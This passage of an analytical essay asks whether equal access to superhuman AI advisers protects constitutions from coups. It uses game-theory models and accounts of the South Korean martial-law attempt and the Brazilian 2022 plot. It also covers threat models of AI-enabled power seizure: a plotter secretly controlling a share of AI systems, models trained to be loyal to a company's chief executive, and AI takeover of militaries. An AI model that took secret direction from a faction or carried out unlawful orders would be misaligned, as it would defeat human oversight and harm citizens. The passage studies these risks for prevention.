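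In the top two rows, the institutions face a coordination problem, because each resists only if it expects enough others to resist too. If the court is sure that the army will wait and thinks the legislature will resist with probability p, resisting is worth 8p − 6(1 − p) to the court, which is positive only if p is above 43 per cent.

The bottom row contains a *free-rider* problem, meaning that each would rather let others pay for something all of them want. This problem gets worse as the number of defenders grows. Suppose that any one of n officials could stop a plot by exposing it. Success is worth b to each official, and exposing the plot costs c. If all of them reason alike and cannot consult each other, each one waits with a probability w that makes acting and waiting equally good:

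w^(n−1) = c/b

The chance that nobody acts is therefore

w^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If c is a fifth of b, the plot goes unexposed 4 per cent of the time with two officials and 17 per cent of the time with ten. A single official with no one else to rely on would always act. If the officials agree in advance that the chief auditor will speak first, it is in the auditor's interest to do so, and the plot is always exposed. Better planning can't achieve this without an agreement, because all the officials already plan perfectly.

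### What officers believe about each other

About half of all coup attempts succeed, many of them against governments with more troops. To explain this, Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. According to Lawfare's review, Singh compares three models of a coup: a battle, which the stronger force should win; an election, which the more popular side should win; and a coordination game. He argues for the coordination game, because officers mainly want to end up on the same side as each other.

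Firepower therefore matters less to plotters than making success look inevitable. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact", in which the plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides.

Private opposition to a coup is therefore not enough to stop it. The opponents need *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Singh takes much of this idea from the political scientist Michael Chwe, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes how senior officers in a room may each dislike the plan but, hearing nobody object, conclude that the others support it.

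Singh's evidence can be interpreted in other ways. Coups by high-ranking officers succeed more often. This fits his theory because senior officers can influence what a whole army expects, but they also command more soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that Singh thinks came close to succeeding because the plotters controlled the messages other officers received. The attempt collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messages in that case.

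A few unconditional loyalists can have a disproportionate effect. If the court in the example will resist whatever the others do, the outcome in which nobody resists is no longer stable. The army and the legislature each know that one more institution is enough to stop the plot, and they only have to settle which of them will join the court.

### A constitution as a shared signal

Citizens have a coordination problem like the officers'. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models a ruler who needs the support of some citizens but not all. If every group resists an abuse, the ruler falls. But he can take from one group and share the gains with another, which then has a reason to keep quiet. Without help, groups with such different interests will find it hard to agree on when to resist.

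A constitution can help by specifying in advance which acts everyone will treat as a reason to resist, whoever the victim is. Rulers then respect these limits out of self-interest, because breaking the limits would unite the country against them. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing.

The limits have to be clear enough for people to recognise a violation at the same time. Tanks outside a parliament are an obvious violation, but a slow self-coup alarms different groups at different times, and a superhuman adviser would probably help a president find steps that divide his opponents. The opponents' advisers could warn each group that the president was close to violating a limit, but private warnings wouldn't make the danger common knowledge.

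### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, and his decree banned political activity. South Korean presidents may declare martial law, but the National Assembly can vote to end it. The times below come from The Korea Times' *Timeline* (2025), Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, and Rising and Kim's *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (2024).

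| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Between 10:23 and 10:30 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 10:40 p.m. | The main opposition party calls for an emergency session |
| About 11 p.m. | The speaker summons all lawmakers |
| 11:48 p.m. | Soldiers try to force their way into the Assembly |
| About midnight | More than 150 of the 300 lawmakers have reached the site, enough for a vote |
| 1:02 a.m. | Lawmakers vote 190 to 0 to end martial law |
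| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he is lifting it |

The law solved much of the coordination problem, because lawmakers all knew without having to invent a plan that they could end martial law with a vote in the National Assembly. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey there for nearly 23 minutes and asked citizens to come too, so viewers knew that others were seeing the same appeal. The leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon, also called for an end to martial law, so the resistance crossed party lines.

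Free-riding was weaker than the theory predicts. The motion passed with 39 votes more than it needed, although some members had to climb fences to get in. Perhaps members couldn't be sure how many others would get past the police, or perhaps many wanted to be there whether or not their votes mattered.

The soldiers' and police officers' behaviour was just as important. According to the Constitutional Court's ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), Yoon ordered troops to break down the doors and drag people out, and phoned the national police chief six times. The court concluded that the Assembly could vote only because the public resisted and the troops and police carried out their orders passively. Each soldier only had to be slow, which is far less risky than open refusal and easier for thousands of people to do without agreeing on it first.

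Lawmakers in Yoon's party took longer to act together. Impeachment needed 200 votes and the opposition had 192, so at least eight members of the ruling party had to defect at the same time. On 7 December only three took part in the vote, and the motion failed. By 12 December Han was openly urging the party to support impeachment, and two days later the Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85, with at least 12 votes from his own side. Han's appeal may have told wavering members that others would vote with them. Yoon also gave a defiant speech on 12 December, which may have changed some minds by itself.

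Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that removing Yoon required six votes when only eight of the Constitutional Court's nine seats were filled. Three dissenters could have returned him to office. All eight justices voted to remove him on 4 April 2025.

In February 2026 another court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. It gave the former defence minister 30 years, the former national police chief 12 and the former Seoul police chief 10 (JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* (2026)). A ruling on Yoon's appeal is due on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors want the death penalty (EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026)). In a separate case, an appeal court found that he had sent drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law, but on 4 December 2026 it cut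 his sentence from 30 years to 23 (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)).

The failure of Yoon's martial law attempt may make separate defenders look stronger than they are. OPB's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) describes the attempt as poorly planned, and if both sides had had equally good advice, it would have helped the plotters plan better. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* accepts that the attempt looked clumsy but argues that democracy "barely survived". GIGA Focus Asia (2025) warns that partisan networks in the security forces can threaten even well-established democracies. A month after the vote, Yoon's security service and thousands of his supporters still turned back investigators who came to arrest him.

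### Brasília, late 2022

Brazil's plot failed in private, before any soldiers moved. Jair Bolsonaro had lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Federal police say he and his allies planned to use a decree on 15 December to suspend the electoral court's powers. The navy's commander was ready to comply, but the army and air force commanders refused, and Bolsonaro never signed the decree (ABC News' *Brazil's Bolsonaro planned and participated in a 2022 coup plot*). He has denied wrongdoing.

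The army's refusal seems to have stopped the coup plan. According to DW's *Brazil military leaders told police Bolsonaro mulled a coup*, the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, testified that an attempt would possibly have gone ahead if the army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, had agreed. Freire Gomes instead said that he would have to arrest the president. Baptista recalled that Bolsonaro got "scared" when he saw how little military support he had (The Brazilian Report, 2024). Both commanders had reason to emphasise their resistance when they spoke to investigators, but their accounts match the police's version of why the plan stopped.

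Few people had to coordinate in this case. A president who wants the army's help has to ask for it, and a commander who controls most of the troops knows that his answer matters, so he has little chance to leave the resistance to others. The plotters tried to make refusing harder, and police say that a pro-Bolsonaro network attacked the reluctant officers online. AI could make such campaigns cheaper and more personal.

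On 11 September 2025, a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and seven allies, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months (International IDEA's *Brazil* (2025)). Four of the five judges voted to convict. Five of the eight defendants were military officers, and Brazil had usually given coup plotters amnesty, according to Global Voices' *For the first time in its history Brazil sentences military officers* (2025).

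Punishing people for a failed coup helps deter the next officer from joining one only if he expects the punishment to last. In May 2026 Brazil's Congress changed how courts calculate sentences for coup-related crimes, and on 6 December a majority of the Supreme Court voted to uphold the change. Bolsonaro, now under house arrest, may therefore serve less time, though nobody yet knows how much less (The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law that could reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's* (2026)).

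Both plots failed, so they show how separate defenders can win but not how often they do. Researchers writing in Asia Times counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including Yoon's. More than half of the attempts in democracies targeted the courts or the legislature, the bodies that would have to organise the resistance.

### What would advisers change?

Advisers could help defenders most by telling each of them what the others are likely to do. Suppose the court thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the legislature will resist, and the court's adviser correctly raises that estimate to 50 per cent. The new estimate is above the 43 per cent threshold, so this small improvement in information leads the court to resist instead of surrendering.

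But these forecasts can be self-fulfilling. If every adviser predicts that the other institutions will wait, every client waits and every forecast comes true. If they all predict that two particular institutions will resist, that comes true as well. Defenders who consult copies of one model may all get the same prediction, which would help them coordinate quickly, but they might all give up.

Before a crisis, advisers could also draft a pledge that specifies which acts its signatories will resist, who will speak first and where a legislature will meet if it can't reach its chamber. A public pledge would add to what Weingast thinks a constitution provides, and it would save time. In Seoul, the vote came about two and a half hours after the declaration. A secure way to vote remotely would have let the members whom police kept out take part. But the plotters would gain speed too, and remote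 voting would give them a new system to attack.

A faithful adviser might instead tell its client to wait and join the winner. In the table, resisting benefits the client only in the middle row, where the client's choice decides the result. An adviser that considered only these benefits would discourage people from resisting alone or joining a resistance that already had enough members. Yet a lone objector can start a resistance, and extra volunteers protect it if fewer people turn up than expected. Outside the Assembly in Seoul, an opposition spokesperson grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed. An adviser concerned only with her safety would not have recommended this.

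The advice would change if clients told their advisers that they valued doing their duty. An institution that valued resisting for its own sake at more than 2 would join even when the other two were already resisting. If it valued resisting at more than 6, it would resist even if the other two did not.

The plotters' adviser would try to influence the same beliefs. It could make false reports of surrender more convincing, and defenders who knew this might also doubt true reports of resistance. Acts that many people witness directly, such as a recorded vote, would then become more valuable than private assurances.

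### Plotters have to trust each other too

A plot is also a group of separate people, and its leader has to convince them that he will keep his promises. The economist Myerson models leaders who compete for power and are tempted, once they have won, not to pay what they owe their supporters. A leader whom nobody can hold to account can recruit only limited support. He does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down for cheating them, and in some versions of the model he can't recruit anybody without such a check.

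If each conspirator had an independent adviser, it would warn him about this and point out that the first to inform may get leniency, while the last may get 30 years in prison. Giving every individual equally good advice could therefore weaken a plot more than giving each side equally good advice. The leader might respond by insisting that everyone use an adviser he controls.

A president plotting to seize power might also need fewer conspirators. In US law, the *unitary executive* theory holds that the president controls the whole executive branch. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI eliminates those constraints. With AI carrying out his orders, a president would no longer have to persuade a reluctant general or police chief, but the defenders would still have to persuade each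 other.

### Equal access for separate branches

Hadshar and her co-authors at Forethought propose sharing strategic AI with legislators and auditors as well as the head of state. This would give each branch good advice, but it would not unite them.

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar considers a related hope that people will coordinate to stop extreme concentration of power, since hardly anybody wants it. Her main worry is that they may no longer understand what is happening, either because events move too fast or because powerful people deliberately confuse them. Good advisers for every branch would help with this, especially if some of their analysis were public and the same for everybody. For example, when a court publishes its finding that a decree is unlawful, the army and the legislature learn of it at the same time, and each knows that the other has heard.

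She also warns that AI may replace the government and court staff who would otherwise object, and that these systems may have no good way to report abuses. Giving the leaders of each branch equal access wouldn't bring back those lower-level objectors, whose passive resistance mattered so much in Seoul.

Making their replacements politically neutral would not be enough. Davidson estimates in the AXRP interview that a plotter could succeed with secret control of about 10 per cent of AI systems if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Such systems would always be in the waiting column of the table. To protect a constitution, at least some of them would need instructions to refuse or report specific unlawful orders, and the branches would have to agree on those instructions before a crisis.

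## When does absolute competence matter whatever rivals have?

If a president, a general and a legislature all get better advisers at the same time, none of them gains a lead, so it may seem that nothing important would change. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the strongest argument of this kind, about states racing to build superintelligence. They argue that advantage is "necessarily relative", in reply to advocates of a race, who assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If AI improved armies only gradually, other states could develop their own systems and stay roughly level. A decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in military power that also undermined rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) writes that a breakthrough shared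 by everyone isn't decisive, and that there may be no absolute level of ability at which an AI becomes dominant.

Both arguments are convincing about advantage, but a country's safety also depends on things that have little to do with who is ahead. One of these is nuclear deterrence, which works as long as each side can retaliate after a first strike. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that AI's most significant effect on global security would come from undermining deterrence, if AI can do so. Whether it can may depend more on the physics of finding submarines and missiles than on which side has the better AI. If two rivals could each destroy the other's ability to retaliate, neither would have a lead, but both would have a strong reason to strike first.

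### Tasks that would be hard without a rival

A faction that plans its supplies badly can fail even if its rival plans just as badly, because its soldiers still need fuel and food. A column of trucks can't cross a flooded river even if nobody is defending the far bank. Moving materials takes time and some events are unpredictable, so even a clever adviser can't do everything its client wants. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that writers on AI safety sometimes treat the physical world as a chessboard, where the smarter player always finds a way to win. Kaveh is writing about human extinction, but the point also applies to coups.

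Absolute competence also matters in governing. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions officers who seized power in Ghana, then handed it back to a more democratic government because so many people were dissatisfied with how they ran the country. Their main problem was the state of the country, not the skill of their opponents. With better advice on running an economy, they might have stayed in power even if the opposition had equally good advice.

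### When longer plans become possible

If a plan needs all n of its steps to work, like the 20-step plot in an earlier example, and each works with probability p, the whole plan works with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to estimate how long a task an AI model can complete. The longest task that it completes with probability s has about this many steps:

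n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right has at least an even chance of completing up to six steps. The maximum rises to 68 steps at 99 per cent and 138 at 99.5 per cent.

In an invented example, plotters have five possible plans, with 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 steps. Defenders exactly as skilled as the plotters stop half the plans that work as designed. The plotters act only if their overall chance of success is at least 25 per cent, so a plan needs at least an even chance of working as designed. Both sides' advisers then improve together, halving their errors each time. The table's last column adds a defensive project, explained below the table.

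| Errors per step, both sides | Longest plan worth trying | Plans worth trying | 20-step plan succeeds | 20-step plan succeeds, with the defensive project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 steps | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 13 steps | 0 | 18% | 16% |
| 2.5% | 27 steps | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| 1.25% | 55 steps | 4 | 39% | 15% |
| 0.625% | 110 steps | 5 | 44% | 10% |

The two sides are equally skilled in every row, yet without the defensive project the number of plans worth trying rises from none to five as errors fall. There are still no attempts when errors fall from 10 to 5 per cent, so an observer might conclude that better advice is harmless, but two more halvings, to 1.25 per cent, make four plans worth trying.

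Greater skill can also make new defences possible. In the last column, the defenders have a 40-step project, such as overhauling how the army authorises orders, that stops every plot if they complete it without a mistake. At first they almost never succeed. As both sides improve, the plotters' chance of success peaks at 19 per cent, which is too low to make an attempt worthwhile, and then falls. Whether equal gains in skill lead to new attempts therefore depends on whether the defenders have an equally ambitious project they can finish in time. Software maintainers in 2026 often left known flaws unrepaired for months, and legislatures may be slower.

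The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can recover from one. If the plotters could repeat any failed step once, an error rate of 5 per cent would effectively fall to 0.25 per cent, and the longest plan worth trying would grow from 13 steps to 276. A second attempt is realistic when drafting a decree, but an officer who has refused to join a coup may report it before anyone can ask him again.

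Sinha and colleagues also had AI models repeat a very simple step, looking up numbers in a list and adding them to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, got almost every first step right but had usually made a mistake within 15 turns. This was partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this weakness, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These 2025 results suggest that a model can become capable of much longer tasks while seeming to improve little on short ones. But winning over a series of colonels is very different from adding numbers, partly because the colonels may talk to each other between meetings.

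### Plots that need fewer people

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about AI that companies use internally, predicts that a small group with highly advanced AI could organise a coup that would once have needed many conspirators. Smaller plots are more likely to stay secret. If each conspirator independently has a 5 per cent chance of informing, a plot of 50 people stays secret 8 per cent of the time, a plot of ten 60 per cent, and a plot of three 86 per cent. A small group might also avoid the paper trail that human intermediaries tend to leave. An equally good adviser for the defenders does not fully restore the balance, because it can't use a warning that nobody gives.

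An AI adviser can do the work of the lawyers and analysts who help plan a coup, but somebody still has to carry out the orders. Replacing soldiers takes automation, which *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) examines. Human officers can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it as plainly unlawful, and each one replaced by an obedient machine leaves one fewer person who could do so. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft follow an emerging model in which one crewed plane directs a handful of autonomous drones, replacing pilots who could have hesitated. Torges argues that the risk depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force, so it rises long before an army is fully automated.

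A leader with human helpers also has to justify himself to them. Davidson points out that someone attempting a self-coup today needs plausible reasons that supporters can rally behind, whereas AI systems might simply follow instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two broader checks. A government can't antagonise its security forces too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did, and the public can revolt as a last resort. Automation weakens the first check, and AI that helps the state predict and shut down unrest weakens the second. If every faction had the same AI, each could attempt what previously required a broad coalition.

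Torges suggests adapting safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons. Armies could verify that orders are genuine and limit how much of the force any one person or system can reach. Commanders have good reason to accept both measures, which protect their own control. They are likely to resist rules that require a second party to approve the use of force or machines to refuse unlawful orders, although these are the measures that would stop a commander's own coup.

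A forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, applies the argument about smaller coalitions to hacking. It predicts that offensive skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview will spread to other companies and eventually to open models, considerably shrinking the smallest coalition that could cause serious political disruption. One commenter replies that secret flaws are valuable to attackers but would quickly lose their value if everybody could find them, and that a capable model would help overworked defenders. The reply is convincing for software whose owners can repair it quickly, but less so for the many projects with a backlog of repairs. However, causing disruption is much easier than taking power, because a group that can shut down a city's electricity still has to persuade the army to obey it.

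### People without advisers, and deals between those who have them

Even when rival factions have equal access to superhuman advice, people who belong to no faction may have none. If two parties become much more persuasive, their gains may cancel out at the election, but a voter without an adviser faces two superhuman campaigns and could be misled by both. In the earlier example of two factions plotting against a constitution, doubling both factions' efforts left the odds between them unchanged but made the constitution less likely to survive.

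Factions that share some interests can both gain from better advice, because a good adviser can find deals that neither side had noticed. Suppose a president and a general disagree about two issues. The first is worth 80 to the president and 20 to the general, and the second is worth 20 to the president and 80 to the general. If they split each issue equally, each gets 50. If each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, each gets 80. These gains don't cancel out when both sides have good advice, but the deal may harm other people. If the issues are the date of the next election and the army's budget, the president could get a later election and the general more money, leaving voters worse off.

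Other deals would benefit nearly everyone. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which every state would prefer mutual restraint and races only if it expects the others to. Reliable verification that nobody was racing would make them all safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might even insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their armed forces. The argument is that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and a fully automated army might have nobody who could disobey a disastrous order. The adversaries may be reluctant to agree, since their commanders may come to see AI systems as faster and cheaper than people.

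### Moves that nobody can undo

Equal access may arrive too late to matter if one faction has already used a short lead to do something permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that countries or companies at the frontier of technology could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. Forethought adds that a leading AI project could extend its lead by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on its competitors. A president who got a superhuman adviser six months early might use the time to fill a court whose judges serve for life. Those judges would still be there even if the opposition later got an equally good adviser.

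Wu reasonably doubts that short leads are so powerful, because turning a breakthrough into power takes time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States didn't test an atomic bomb until July 1945, and having the bomb first didn't give it control of the world. Rivals usually need less time to find a way to resist than the leader needs to dominate them. This argument is more reassuring for states, which have their own armies and territory, than for a legislature whose leaders a president could arrest in one night.

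The value of a head start also depends on the pace of progress. Cotra points out that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same lead in months becomes a much larger lead in capability. For example, if AI systems became twice as capable every year, a company three months ahead would have systems about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If they became twice as capable every month, the company's systems would be eight times as capable.

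### Could one company overpower a state?

Cotra thinks a lead of this kind could give one company power over governments. As criminals and foreign armies use more AI, she argues, states will need AI to protect themselves. If one company's systems are far ahead, no others may be good enough. The company could train the systems it sells to the police and the army to be loyal to its chief executive, or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten even the American military.

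Keeping several companies level could prevent this, but Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She is also interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would have to check that they follow both rules.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than accounts like Cotra's suggest. He is mainly responding to the fear that rogue AI will overthrow governments, but a firm trying to seize power would face many of the same obstacles. An AI would have to take control of existing weapons, build its own, or get armed forces to stand down. Steckler once commanded a military company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled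 almost none of it, even if they had controlled the internet and the power grid.

Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made mounted cavalry obsolete. The US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any one obstacle but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them.

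The multiplication of probabilities that limits long plans also supports his conclusion. If a takeover needed six independent developments, each with a 60 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all six would be about 5 per cent. But the developments might share a cause. A major war could push an army to automate, speed up weapons production and weaken oversight at once. If the six always happened together, the chance of all six would be 60 per cent.

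Steckler's evidence is strongest against an attacker who starts without weapons or legal authority. A president or a general already commands armed forces, and Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Steckler seems closer to right about companies in the near future, because even the drones armies use today need people to launch them. nonplus also gives company leaders relatively low odds because their own government could stop them. Cotra's scenario would become more likely if armies replaced much of their equipment with systems from a single supplier. The scenario also assumes one company has pulled far ahead, so it is mainly a reason to doubt that symmetric access would last.

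### Is there a ceiling on strategic skill?

Greater skill opens up fewer new plans if politics is partly unpredictable. Suppose each step in the five plans also has a 3 per cent chance of failing because of an unforeseeable event, such as a sudden illness. Even a perfect adviser could then manage plans of at most 22 steps, and four of the five plans would never be worth trying. Small differences between advisers would also matter little. If an adviser halved its error rate from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent per step, the chance that a 20-step plan worked as designed would rise only from 53.3 to 53.8 per cent.

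Some evidence fits a ceiling. The best forecasting bots have caught up with teams of professionals but not yet passed them, which could mean that both are approaching the limit of what anyone can predict. But the bots were far behind in 2025, so they may still be improving and soon pass the professionals. Correspondence chess is a clearer case of small gaps ceasing to matter, since engines have made almost every game a draw, though chess has fixed rules and no hidden information. Wu also expects diminishing returns to AI development, which would let rivals catch up with a leader who had hit a bottleneck.

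There is also evidence against a ceiling, at least at the human level. AI has overtaken expert humans at persuading people in writing. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found that the length of software tasks leading models could complete doubled every seven months. A formula from Sinha and colleagues, who cite this finding, shows that task length can keep doubling even while accuracy on each step improves by less and less. Flattening scores on short tests are therefore weak evidence that further skill would be useless in a long political campaign.

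A good adviser can also prepare for events it can't predict. For example, a faction can agree on who will replace its leader if he falls ill, without knowing when that will happen. Long plans could therefore work better than the unpredictability of single events suggests.

Even with a ceiling, the threshold effect would apply to plans below it. In the example with unforeseeable failures, the 20-step plan becomes worth trying once errors fall to about 0.4 per cent. If both sides then kept improving equally, the plotters' chances would hardly change, but the plan would remain worth trying unless the defenders found a new way to stop it.
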